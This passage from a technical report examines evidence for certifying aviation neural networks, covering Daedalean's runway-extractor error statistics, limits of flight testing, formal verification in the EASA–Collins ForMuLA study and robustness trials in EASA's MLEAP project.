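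GPS was the only reference available, and Balduzzi and colleagues assume it is uncertain by 10 metres. At 0.3 nautical miles, 10 metres corresponds to 0.37°, so the flights cannot be used to measure errors much smaller than that near the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues report the flight errors in plots and prose, with no table of averages over all approaches.

### Errors on recorded images

The numerical error measures come from recorded input images for the runway extractor. Daedalean's staff labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports by hand, at about 20 seconds each, and added 30,000 synthetic ones. Vero Beach was a new runway for the network, but the surrounding landscape was not entirely new because about 20,000 of the real images came from flights that Daedalean made in the Florida test area to prepare for the demonstration.

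The developers excluded several validation sets of about 2,000 images each from training. One contains random images from the same approaches as the training images, often taken within a fraction of a second of a training image. Three contain complete approaches to runways that appear in training images from other approaches. The hardest contains runways that don't appear in the training images at all. The table gives each set's median error and then its 95th percentile, which 5% of the images exceed.

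| Validation set | Vanishing point, sideways (px) | Vanishing point, height (px) | Inclination (°) | Left–right angle (°) | Bisector angle (°) | Threshold distance (px) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random real images | 0.6 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 16.8 | 0.4 / 1.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 18.3 |
| Synthetic images | 0.5 / 4.3 | 0.5 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 7.1 |
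| Buochs, new approach | 0.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 15.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 31.9 |
| Florida X59, new approach | 1.0 / 11.5 | 1.3 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 0.4 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 12.9 |
| Brno, new approach | 0.6 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 52.8 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 5.8 / 51.6 |
| Unseen runways | 2.9 / 130.2 | 16.8 / 292.4 | 0.9 / 3.5 | 1.7 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 17.3 / 312.5 |

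Balduzzi and colleagues give these numbers as an example from training, after 275 passes through the data, so the final network may do better. They call the 95th percentile the "worst case", but at six images a second an approach would exceed it about every three seconds on average.

On unseen runways, the median errors in the height of the vanishing point and in the threshold distance are more than ten times those on random images. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorised some features of the training runways, and suggest more data, a simpler network or stronger variation of the training images. The good approaches at Vero Beach do not necessarily contradict this result, because those flights covered one airport near the training area, filtering smoothed the output, and the GPS reference was coarse.

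The network's uncertainty estimates are also worse on unseen runways. If they were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 68% of errors would fall within one estimated standard deviation. The actual figures are 23% for the height of the vanishing point, 22% for the left–right angle and 27% for the threshold distance. The Kalman filter weights each measurement by its estimated uncertainty, so on a new runway it would give these measurements too much weight.

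These images do not include a proper test set, because the project did not collect and label one. Balduzzi and colleagues use the validation images instead. To show how the measured errors would lead to a generalisation bound, they assume that a million test images had given the same results, and they leave out a runway with biased errors. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 trained annotators about six weeks.

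Even those images would provide less evidence than their number suggests, because errors persist from frame to frame. Balduzzi and colleagues found that they last between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, averaged over the training approaches. If errors last three seconds, a 90-second approach is equivalent to only about 30 independent images for estimating an average error, and the million images to about 56,000.

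The researchers also simulated the filter by running it up to 20 times on artificial network errors along each of two invented approaches. They found much less noise and no large outliers. This result is weakened because the simulated errors were independent from frame to frame, unlike the measured ones. The researchers say that a complete analysis would have to allow for this.

### What a number of successful approaches can support

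A simple calculation shows how much a short flight campaign can establish. Suppose that each approach fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n approaches all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than p. Setting it to exactly 5% and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3,

and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in n independent approaches supports a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

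For 18 approaches without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 17% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 15%. Even 18 successful approaches in Florida would therefore have been compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven. Two approaches at Vero Beach produced no guidance. Counting only these two as failures, and treating all 18 approaches as independent, raises the 95% limit to about 31%.

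The two flights took about three and a quarter hours for 18 approaches. At that pace, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 approaches without a failure, or about 540 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million approaches, or about 62 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft. For catastrophic failures, where the target is one in a billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. If Daedalean retrained the network along the way, the earlier approaches would strictly be evidence about a different network.

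The seven approaches are also unlikely to be independent, because they were flown to the same runway on one evening, with the same camera, in the same weather and in light that changed only gradually. Something about that runway that causes the network to make errors could make all seven fail together, so seven successes there show little about other runways.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the pilots flew in. A condition that occurs on one landing in a thousand has a 98% chance of never appearing in 18 approaches, so the system could fail every time it occurs without failing during the tests. Pilots can seek out some rare conditions, as they did with glare, steep descents and sharp turns, but they cannot safely seek out all of them.

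Balduzzi and colleagues divided the space of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found recorded images in about 700. The empty boxes are situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far off to one side, or a large angle to the runway at very short range. They propose to fill these boxes with synthetic images and altered copies of real ones. They also found too few images in bad weather and none of runways wider than 50 metres, and that the data needed desert backgrounds. They say the data are not complete enough.

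### Small changes to the image

Balduzzi and colleagues use "robustness" both for rough flying and for the formula that converts the extractor's six numbers into a position. For many aircraft positions, they calculated how many metres or degrees the result changes when one of the six numbers is slightly wrong. They describe the distance, altitude, glide slope and sideways deviation as robust to such errors, with four exceptions. Three involve the left–right angle, for instance when the aircraft is high and far away. This angle is also one of those with larger errors on unseen runways, where its median error is 1.7° instead of 0.4°. They recommend analysing the combination further.

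Engineers could use this calculation to set the tolerance δ of a robustness proof. But the calculation starts from an error in the output and does not show how large an error a small change in the image can cause.

In another experiment, Daedalean's engineers tested what information the network uses. They moved a blurred square of 8 × 8 pixels across the runway crop, ran the network for each position, and recorded how much the computed aircraft position shifted. Across images from three approaches, they found that the network depended mainly on the runway's corners and lines and on the horizon. They then blurred either the whole runway or everything except the runway. In almost all cases, blurring the runway increased the errors much more. The engineers chose the blur in advance and did not search for the change that would increase the errors most.

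A review of the images with the largest errors found distant runways, runways at very close range outside the operating limits, and mistakes in the human labels. The review covered only images that Daedalean already had, whereas an adversarial attack would create new ones.

The public report gives no results from such an attack or from formal verification. Balduzzi and colleagues leave "robustness (sensitivity to small perturbations)" to "a full process". They randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the images during training, which probably makes the network less sensitive to such changes, but they state no perturbation budget ε within which the network's outputs are safe.

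Neither more flights nor a larger test set would fill this gap. If each value in a single runway crop can change by at most one grey level, the crop has 3^49,152 possible versions, and each flight image shows only one of them.

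## Formal proofs in the EASA–Collins Aerospace study

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace set out to prove properties of a neural network that estimates the remaining working life of a mechanical bearing. According to Collins Aerospace, the project ran from October 2021 to March 2023. EASA says its aims were to review formal methods for machine learning and their limits, find efficient ways to apply them to stability and robustness, and identify those that could serve as means of compliance with the objectives in EASA's concept paper. The concept paper is EASA's guidance for applicants who use machine learning.

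Maintenance staff use the bearing estimate on the ground, so an error leads to early or late replacement and does not move an aircraft's controls. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that the bearing estimator demonstrated this in practice, but it gives no counts of proofs or running times. Conference papers by Collins researchers and a test problem that the company submitted to an annual competition for verification tools give more detail about the properties.

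### The bearing-life estimator

Two Collins researchers, Kirov and Rollini (2024), describe the estimator in *Benchmark* as a convolutional neural network. Such a network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across its input to detect the same patterns at every position. The input is a time window, a table of recent values of several condition indicators, which are numbers that engineers compute from sensor signals to track wear, such as the strength of a vibration. The output is the remaining useful life.

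The competition version contains three networks with different numbers of filters and input sizes. Both affect how hard a proof is, because each filter produces one neuron for every position it is applied to. Eight filters at 400 positions give 3,200 neurons in a layer, and 16 filters at 800 positions give 12,800.

### The properties and their budgets

Kirov and Rollini wrote two kinds of requirement as formulas, stability and monotonicity. Stability has the same meaning as in EASA's documents. Monotonicity means that signs of growing wear should not lengthen a bearing's estimated life, because bearings do not recover from wear.

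The competition's organisers call the first property "robustness". Cofer (2023), presenting ForMuLA for Collins in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, used the word differently. He used "stability" for disturbances around the training data and "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, which are much like the abnormal inputs that engineers use in DO-178C tests. His outline of the project lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as separate properties that the partners verified, and includes an assessment of how the methods scale. The partners also checked data quality with statistical methods.

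Collins chose the perturbation budgets for the competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes stability properties that change between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity properties that shift values by 5% to 20%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the same ranges. Kirov and Rollini offer the properties for assessing whether existing tools apply and how they scale, which explains the wide ranges. A budget for certification would have to come from the sensor's measured noise, and a sensor with a 40% error would probably count as broken.

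The limit of 16 inputs matters as much as the percentage, because all other values in the window stay exactly as recorded. A proof therefore does not cover noise on every reading at once, and a proof for one group of 16 readings does not apply to a different group. Under the same limit, each proof for the runway extractor, whose crop has 49,152 values, would cover changes to about five pixels, and there would be more than 10⁶¹ ways to choose the 16 values.

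A percentage also allows larger changes to large readings than to small ones. In the slides *Robustness Verification*, which cite ForMuLA, Ducoffe (2024) draws the allowed region as a box that extends 5% of each input's value to either side. Under that rule a reading of zero cannot change at all, but a real sensor has some noise even when the true value is zero. Adding a fixed allowance to the percentage would fix this.

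Ducoffe writes the property as

max over Z in Ω of g(Z; X) ≤ 0, where g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z) ).

X is the recorded input, Ω the box around it, Z any input in the box, and fᵢ the network's i-th output. The lowest and highest acceptable outputs are lᵢ(X) and uᵢ(X). If g is positive, some output is outside its acceptable range by that amount. This form is more flexible than a single tolerance δ because the limits can depend on X. An error of 50 hours hardly matters for a bearing with 2,000 hours left, but it could be dangerous for one with 40.

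### From a requirement to a verdict

A toy estimator with two inputs shows the whole path. Let a be the older and b the newer of two vibration readings, and let the network compute

h₁ = ReLU(a), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), y = 300 − 100·h₁ − 100·h₂,

where y is the remaining life in hours. For readings of zero or more, this is the same as y = 300 − 100 × (the larger reading). The recorded window is a = 1.0 and b = 1.2, so y = 180.

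Suppose the maintenance engineers require that sensor noise must not change the estimate by more than 10 hours, and the noise is at most 5% according to the sensor's data sheet. The first step is to write this requirement as numerical ranges. The older reading can lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the newer one between 1.14 and 1.26, and the acceptable outputs between 170 and 190 hours.

Next, the engineers restate the question as a search for a counterexample, because tools in the competition read a file that describes one. Here, a counterexample is a pair of readings inside the box for which y is below 170 or above 190.

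Interval analysis gives h₁ between 0.95 and 1.05, h₂ between 0.09 and 0.31, and therefore y between 164 and 196. That range extends past both limits, so the result is inconclusive. The true range is only 174 to 186, because y depends only on the newer reading when b is larger than a.

The engineers can then look for a real violation by running the network on many points in the box. They will find none here, but the property remains undecided. They can then cut the range of the older reading into smaller pieces and repeat the interval analysis on each. Two pieces give bounds of 169 to 191, which are still too wide. Four pieces give bounds of 171.5 to 188.5 each, which proves the property because the four pieces cover the whole box. Ducoffe's g has a maximum of −4, so the estimate stays at least 4 hours inside its limits.

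With a 10% budget, the 10-hour requirement fails. The newer reading can reach 1.32, where y = 168. About one random point in six violates the limits, so simulation finds a counterexample almost immediately and no further analysis is needed. The requirement holds for budgets up to about 8.3%.

Other requirements follow the same path:

| Requirement on the toy estimator | Counterexample to look for | Verdict |
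| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise of 5% changes the estimate by at most 10 hours | y < 170 or y > 190 | Proved after splitting into four |
| Noise of 10% changes the estimate by at most 10 hours | y < 170 or y > 190 | Refuted, for example at a = 1.0, b = 1.32 |
| Raising the newer reading by up to 20% never lengthens the estimate | y > 180 | Proved at once |
| For any readings up to 3.5, the estimate is not negative | y < 0 | Refuted, since a reading of 3.5 gives −50 hours |

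The last row is a robustness property in Cofer's sense if the design domain ends at, say, 2.5 and a faulty sensor can read higher. An engineer could add a final ReLU so that the estimate never drops below zero, and the property would then hold. But an estimate of zero would wrongly indicate a worn-out bearing when the sensor had failed, so the system would also need to check the sensor reading.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues combined the same two kinds of analysis on a real estimator. They encoded the properties as linear constraints and checked them with an existing verification tool. To make the analysis more complete and help it scale, they developed a two-step method that uses abstract interpretation and falsification by simulation. Simulation turns some cases that abstract interpretation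 leaves open into definite failures.

Linear constraints can express things an engineer knows about a bearing that a box cannot. In one of the study's requirements, "monotonic" describes the sequence of an indicator's values in a time window, not how the estimated life responds to that indicator. In the toy estimator, the equivalent is the condition a ≤ b. This condition excludes points in the 10% box where vibration falls, such as a = 1.1, b = 1.08. Without it, a tool might report a counterexample from a situation the requirement was not meant to cover.

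Kirov and colleagues conclude that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. This claim is about the method and does not mean that the estimator met every requirement at every budget.

### Properties of the whole input space

Noise must not change the estimate much for any bearing at any stage of wear. Formally, for any two inputs x and x′ within ε of each other, the outputs must differ by at most δ. This global property is harder to check than the local version, in which x is a recorded window with a known estimate. Here x can be anywhere in the design domain, so a tool has to reason about two copies of the network at once, one for each input, which doubles the number of neurons.

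Kirov and colleagues avoided this by replacing each global property with a set of local ones, defined at the points of the test dataset. This leaves most of the input space uncovered. If each box spans a tenth of the range of each of 16 inputs, one box covers one part in 10¹⁶ of the space, and a million non-overlapping boxes cover one part in ten billion.

One point in favour of their approach is that most of that space consists of windows no bearing would produce, such as vibration that jumps from minimum to maximum and back at every reading. Real data occupy a much smaller region, and test points lie in it by construction. Cofer lists computing this region and testing within it among promising techniques. But the local proofs don't show how much of the region they cover. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and leave empirical evidence for the reduction and a mathematical limit on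 its error to future work.

Until recently, the competition's file format also could not express global stability. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the old format did not support properties that apply the same network more than once. A new version released in 2026 does, so engineers can now state global stability in a standard file, though a tool still has to handle two copies of the network.

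### Computing effort

The competition's rules indicate how much computing researchers consider reasonable. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each property, and these limits may add up to at most six hours per benchmark. Ladner and colleagues give the example of 100 properties with 3.6 minutes each. Teams choose one of three rented cloud machines of equal cost, one of which has a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The large penalty discourages teams from entering unsound tools.

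A company seeking approval could run an analysis for far longer than 3.6 minutes. But if every extra uncertain neuron doubles the work, a week of computing, which is 2,800 times longer, would be enough for only 11 more. Splitting inputs has a similar problem. The toy estimator needed one reading cut into four pieces. If all 16 disturbed readings in a competition property needed the same treatment, there would be about 4.3 billion pieces, and analyzing them at one millisecond each would take about 50 days.

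Modern tools do much better than this in typical cases. Cofer recommends α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet, along with the best tools from the competition, for work on robustness and generalisation. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first overall and NNV fifth. These rankings combine all the benchmarks, so they do not show how the tools compare on the bearing estimator.

Teams in the competition lose no points for an undecided property, but in a certification project it leaves a requirement without evidence. The applicant's engineers then have to shrink the budget, simplify the network or find another argument.

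### What engineers can do with a counterexample

A counterexample is more useful than a failed test statistic because it is a specific input that anyone can run again. It still needs checking because verification tools and the software that runs the network round numbers differently, so one program may compute an estimate of 169.99995 hours and another 170.00003. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input or output limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output in a fixed reference program breaks the limit only within a margin of 0.0001, the team keeps its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

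A separate Collins study found a real counterexample. Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a Boeing neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. Cofer reports that when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns away, as it should. When the other aircraft is approaching and at the minimum distance, the network does not turn away. Cofer classes this as unintended behaviour and asks how to improve the training, which used reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error.

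Retraining is an obvious response, but it changes the network's weights, so proofs about the old network no longer apply and engineers must run them again. Engineers can instead keep the network unchanged and add a monitor and a backup, as in the taxiing system that Cima and colleagues discuss. In a flight demonstration by Collins and its partners, software predicted the paths of both aircraft under the network's plan and under a backup planner's plan, and a selector chose between the plans. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network.

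### Objectives and admitted limits

Collins Aerospace writes that the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives in EASA's concept paper. It also credits the project with influencing the paper's text. Objective LM-11 originally covered the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, and EASA split it into LM-11 and LM-12 in the next version. The two kinds of stability need different evidence. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data produce similar networks, which engineers can only examine by training several times or by analysing the algorithm. A proof about one finished network can show that the trained model is stable around the chosen points, but not how it would have turned out with other data.

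Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who were outside the partnership, cite the report as a concrete example of using formal methods at two stages where guidelines encourage them: learning process management and verification of the inference model.

Collins had a commercial interest in this outcome, as one of the goals Cofer listed was to position the company as a technology leader in the area. EASA is more reserved about what the report establishes, writing that it recommends no specific methods or tools and is meant to show opportunities "from a theoretical perspective". Both partners agree on the limits. EASA names the scalability and applicability of the tools as the main challenge and calls for further research on high-dimensional models, which it expected the MLEAP project to take up.

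Cofer suggests two ways for applicants to start. For functions whose failure has only minor effects (level D), an applicant could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical functions, up to level A, he would restrict approval to simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. He explicitly excludes images, and writes that complex networks "will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives".

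Cofer's two starting points would apply differently to the two networks in Daedalean's landing system. Runway detection is at level D, so black-box testing could be enough for the detector. The runway extractor fits neither starting point, because it takes an image as input and feeds a guidance function at level C or A.

### Formal bounds on generalisation

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presented a Collins method that aims for a mathematical guarantee at every point, whereas a statistical generalisation bound limits only the average error. The method applies to networks that approximate a function over a small number of bounded inputs.

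The method divides the input space into regions. For each region, a tool based on abstract interpretation tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout the region. Where the proof fails, the engineers sample or generate new data and split the region into smaller ones, using rules of thumb to limit the new data needed. Clavière reports that Collins used the method to verify the generalisation of a neural-network avionics function.

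The difficulty is that the error depends on the correct answer, which engineers usually know only at their data points. One way to bridge the gap is to assume a limit on how fast the correct answer can change. Let y₀ be the correct value at a data point in the region, v the most that the correct value can differ from y₀ within the region, and [l, u] the range of network outputs that the tool has proved. Then, everywhere in the region,

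error ≤ max(u − y₀, y₀ − l) + v.

Suppose y₀ = 50, v = 1, and the proven range is 48.5 to 51.8. The error is then at most 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, which proves a threshold of 3 but leaves a threshold of 2 undecided. In a region half as wide, v might fall to 0.5 and the proven range might narrow to 49.2 to 51.0. The error there would be at most 1.5, which proves the threshold of 2. If the network's output at the data point were 52.3, dividing the region further could not prove the threshold of 2, because the error at that point would already be 2.3.

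Such a bound needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, and it holds for rare inputs as well as common ones. But it relies on v, and if the correct function has a sudden jump that the engineers overlooked, the bound is wrong. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs with 50 intervals each give 6.25 million regions, which a tool could check in under two hours at a millisecond each. Ten inputs would give almost 10¹⁷ regions and take about three million years. Using small regions only where necessary reduces these numbers but doesn't stop the growth.

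When engineers train a network to replace a large table and save memory, the correct output is known for every entry, so they can check the network against the whole table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which is separate from the Collins work, proposes running the network on every point of a discretised input space and storing corrections for any wrong outputs in a small lookup table. The generalisation gap is then exactly zero on that grid. According to the paper, this meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on verifying generalisation bounds. The guarantee holds only for inputs on the grid. If the table has an entry every 500 metres, software must round a distance to the nearest entry, which introduces an error of up to 250 metres before the network runs.

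Neither approach works for the runway extractor. Splitting each value in its crop into just two intervals would produce 2^49,152 regions. Most of these regions would contain no picture of a runway, and no table or formula gives the correct vanishing point for an arbitrary arrangement of pixels. Cofer names both problems, the size of the networks and the lack of precise requirements, as the reasons perception is the hardest use of machine learning to verify.

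## Robustness trials in EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project

Cofer advised applicants to keep images out of their first approvals for critical functions, and EASA left networks with many inputs to the research that followed ForMuLA. In the MLEAP project, the consultancy Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried formal methods on some of these networks. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. None of its applications involved landing. The closest is a network that looks for dents in photographs of aircraft, since it finds objects in camera images much like the runway detector.

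EASA asked the partners for practicable ways to meet its learning-assurance objectives, mainly for systems that assist a person or share a task with one. The partners describe Task 3, on robustness and stability, in their final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the opinions are the consortium's and not EASA's. In Task 3, the partners tried to meet three objectives from EASA's concept paper: stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11), stability of the trained model (LM-12), and verification that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions (LM-13).

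The consortium points out that the ISO/IEC standards on artificial intelligence use "robustness" for both LM-12 and LM-13, so a robustness claim under those standards could mean either.

For each objective the partners could choose between statistical, formal and empirical methods. A statistical test measures performance on a normal data set and again on disturbed copies of it, and the model passes if the drop is small enough. Empirical methods depend on people, for example experts who judge the outputs in a field trial. The partners left these methods out of their experiments because they need too much human work to scale.

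### A partner that sells verification software

Numalis sells Saimple, one of the tools that the project evaluated. Saimple verifies neural networks by abstract interpretation. Numalis also presented the Task 3 results at the closing event in July 2024 (slides in EASA 2024). It edits the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the robustness of neural networks, from which the consortium took much of its framework.

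The consortium graded ten verification tools and gave Saimple the best marks. Saimple is the only tool with the top grade for the stability of the inference model, and the only one with any grade for relevance, a property that indicates which parts of the input a network relied on. The consortium based the grades on the tools' documentation, the methods behind them and its own general knowledge, without testing all ten on the same networks. It credits α,β-CROWN with a very good performance in the 2021 verification competition but did not run it, so these trials can't show whether it would have performed better than Saimple on large networks.

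The partners used academic tools for two of their six test cases, and they state where Saimple produced no useful result. EASA kept access to the models, data and server for two years after the event, so it could have repeated the trials itself. Outsiders would need Airbus's inspection photographs to repeat the dent detector trials.

| Test case | Network | Input | Tool for formal analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
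| Craters (toy) | Small image classifier | 32 × 32 grey pixels | ERAN, modified |
| Cars and pedestrians (toy) | Tiny YOLOv3 object detector | 640 × 640 colour pixels | Saimple |
| Heart rhythms (toy) | Classifier with five classes | 188 successive readings | Saimple |
| Visual inspection | YOLOv5 object detector, over 21 million parameters | Photographs of aircraft skin | Saimple |
| Air traffic control speech | Wav2Vec, 95 or 317 million parameters, and Kaldi | Sound recordings | Saimple, on Wav2Vec |
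| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 small networks | Five numbers | Nnenum |

### The toy cases

The crater classifier decides whether a picture contains a crater, so that a spacecraft can avoid it when landing. The partners trained it on about 1,000 images from the Rosetta comet mission and analysed it with ERAN, an academic tool from ETH Zurich that uses abstract interpretation. They compared two kinds of shape for enclosing the network's possible values, zonotopes and polytopes. Polytopes fit more closely but take more computation.

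They began with the most general disturbance, in which every pixel can change at once. Then they modelled two defects that can appear in images from a space camera. Radiation leaves a bright straight line across the picture, and light reflecting inside the lens leaves a halo, which they modelled as a grey disc with a brighter rim.

| Disturbance | Largest change, in grey levels out of 255 | Images with a proof that the class stays the same |
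| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,024 pixels | 1 | 86% with zonotopes, 92% with polytopes |
| All 1,024 pixels | 2 | 5% with zonotopes, 12% with polytopes |
| Radiation line | 15 | 99.8% |
| Radiation line | 255 | 50% |
| Halo | 1 | 84% |
| Halo | 10 | 33% |

For half of the images, the pixels along the line could take any value from black to white without changing the network's answer. This is possible because the line is less than two pixels wide and touches only a few dozen of the 1,024 pixels. A line in a different place needs a new proof.

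With a change of one grey level, polytopes proved 83 more images stable than zonotopes did, so at least 83 of the zonotopes' failures were on stable images. The slides from the closing event leave the cause of the remaining failures open with the question "Limitation of the formal approach or true vulnerability?" An adversarial attack could settle some of these cases, but EASA's slides list such attacks as future work, and the robustness trials in the final report include none.

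With the line at full strength, the tool proved the network robust on 68% of the images in one class and 25% in the other. The consortium concluded that the network had not learned one of the classes properly.

For LM-11, the partners retrained the network repeatedly, removing more of the crater images each time. Accuracy began at about 97% and then swung by up to 20 points. It fell sharply with about 10% of the images removed and recovered at about 12%. The images removed just before the fall mostly showed craters from directly above, and the next ones removed showed craters from an angle of about 30°. The network had apparently formed two subgroups of craters, and the data became unbalanced when one of them shrank. The partners also left out one image per class at a time, and some of these omissions caused large drops in accuracy.

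These swings are hard to attribute to the data because training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data can also produce different networks. The partners do not describe any repeated runs on unchanged data, which would show how much of the variation comes from chance.

The trial on the car and pedestrian detector tested computing time. Its images have about 1.2 million values, so the partners disturbed only a patch covering 1% to 15% of the image, placed on and around an object that the network had detected. Saimple needed 15 to 75 minutes per image. The size of the results was also a problem, because a detector computes far more boxes than it displays. It hides those with a low objectness, its score for whether a box contains any object. The verification tool has to compute bounds for the hidden boxes too, and one set of results ran to several hundred gigabytes.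 The consortium therefore recommends filtering the boxes by the bounds on their objectness.

Saimple helped find mistakes in the heart-rhythm classifier's data. The partners tested every example at two disturbance levels, and for one abnormal rhythm the stronger disturbance made more than two thirds of the examples unstable. Some of the unstable examples had doubtful labels, because the recordings lacked waves that a rhythm of that class should contain. A person can check such a label by looking at the recording, so the finding is useful even if Saimple's bounds were too loose for some examples.

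### Visual inspection of aircraft

The inspection system helps maintenance staff find dents and lightning damage, with a target of detecting 95% of the damage. Its network, YOLOv5, finds and labels objects in an image in one pass. The partners trained it for four days on a public collection of 330,000 everyday images with 80 classes of object. They then fine-tuned it for a few minutes on 3,695 Airbus images with three classes, called dent_al, dent_lb and Led Bar.

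Before attempting any proofs, the partners changed the function that each neuron in YOLOv5 applies to its input. They replaced the original SiLU, a smooth curve, with LeakyReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, because this reduced the time and memory needed for the analysis.

A single neuron whose input lies between 1.0 and 1.2 illustrates the reason. LeakyReLU returns these values unchanged, so the tool loses no precision. SiLU bends slightly over the same range, so the tool has to enclose the bend between two straight lines about 0.0014 apart. This loss is tiny, but a SiLU network loses some precision at every neuron whose input can vary, while a LeakyReLU network loses precision only at neurons whose input could be either positive or negative.

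The change also affected how well the network detected damage. The partners measured average precision, a score from 0% to 100% that rewards a detector for finding damage and penalises false alarms. It rose from 52% to 80% for dent_al and fell from 67% to 15% for dent_lb. The partners advise using the new version mainly for dent_al. The proofs therefore concern a full-sized network that differs from the one the inspection project had developed.

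For the proofs, the partners picked 48 test images at random. The images contained 105 boxes, and the network classified 61 of them correctly before any disturbance. A typical dent box measures 40 to 50 pixels on each side, and the partners disturbed an area 10% to 20% larger so that the change affected both the dent and its surroundings. Each analysis took about 30 minutes on the project's server.

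With changes of about one grey level, every box that the network had found stayed stable, including the ones that it had classified wrongly.

The tool computed much wider bounds for boxes the network was unsure about. On one image, the objectness of a clear dent stayed between 0.9296 and 0.9297, while that of a doubtful one ranged from 0.4477 to 0.4616, an interval about 140 times as wide. Across the sample, intervals were about a hundred times wider for boxes with an objectness below 0.5 than for those above 0.9, although the consortium says that this needs further study. Saimple's relevance analysis also showed that the network had based the doubtful detection on pixels with no particular connection to the dent. The partners suggest using both the interval width and the relevance analysis to warn of a possible misclassification.

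These bounds apply to the box scores, and the partners publish no limit on how far a disturbance can move a box. The position of a box matters more in landing, where the software uses it to crop the image for the runway extractor.

For larger disturbances the partners got no meaningful results, because the approximations in the analysis had become too loose. The consortium concludes that networks of this size need a better compromise between precision and speed. A limit of one grey level is small, since ordinary camera noise can exceed it. The computing time also makes it hard to cover a whole flight instead of a sample. One landing approach of the kind Daedalean flew produces about 520 images, which would take nearly 11 days to analyse at 30 minutes each.

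For LM-13, the partners returned to the original SiLU network and used plain testing. They applied artificial disturbances to 522 test images at settings k from 0 to 9 and measured the average precision at each setting.

| Disturbance | Strength at setting k | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of k/10 | dent_al fails at most settings; dent_lb drops sharply, then settles at about 30% |
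| Vertical or horizontal motion blur | 10 × k pixels | Both fail, dent_lb slightly later |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of k/10 | dent_al fails; dent_lb holds out a little longer |
| Brightness | 1 + k/4 | Both fail |

The consortium infers that the training data may contain too few dent_al examples, or that this class is harder to learn, and suggests training on more disturbed images. But the tests provide little information about how much disturbance the network can tolerate. The weakest motion blur already smears the image by 10 pixels, a fifth to a quarter of the width of a typical dent box, so a failure there does not show how the network performs with a blur of two or three pixels. The partners give no units for the standard deviations, so an engineer can't compare them with the noise of a real camera. They also describe the brightness setting as a shift, but it is presumably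 a multiplier, because a shift of one to three grey levels would be barely visible.

The partners also set no limit beyond which the disturbances stop being realistic. According to EASA's slides, the system's operating conditions require "acceptable lighting and blur". The consortium's method is to plot performance against disturbance strength and have an expert judge whether the images where performance becomes inadequate could occur in service. Without this judgement, it is unclear whether a failure at setting 6 is a serious defect or irrelevant.

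The proofs and the tests can't be combined into one argument, although they look complementary, because they cover different networks. The proofs cover changes of one grey level on the LeakyReLU network, and the tests cover large disturbances on the SiLU network. An applicant would have to run both on the network it intends to install.

LM-11 was practical only for the fine-tuning, because each repetition of the full training would have taken four days. The partners removed parts of the Airbus data and fine-tuned the network again. Precision on dent_al stayed at around 55% even after they removed 60% of the data, which suggests that the process needs fewer images than Airbus supplied. Precision on dent_lb started at about 10%, varied erratically, and rose once they had removed around 70% of the data.

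### Speech from air traffic control

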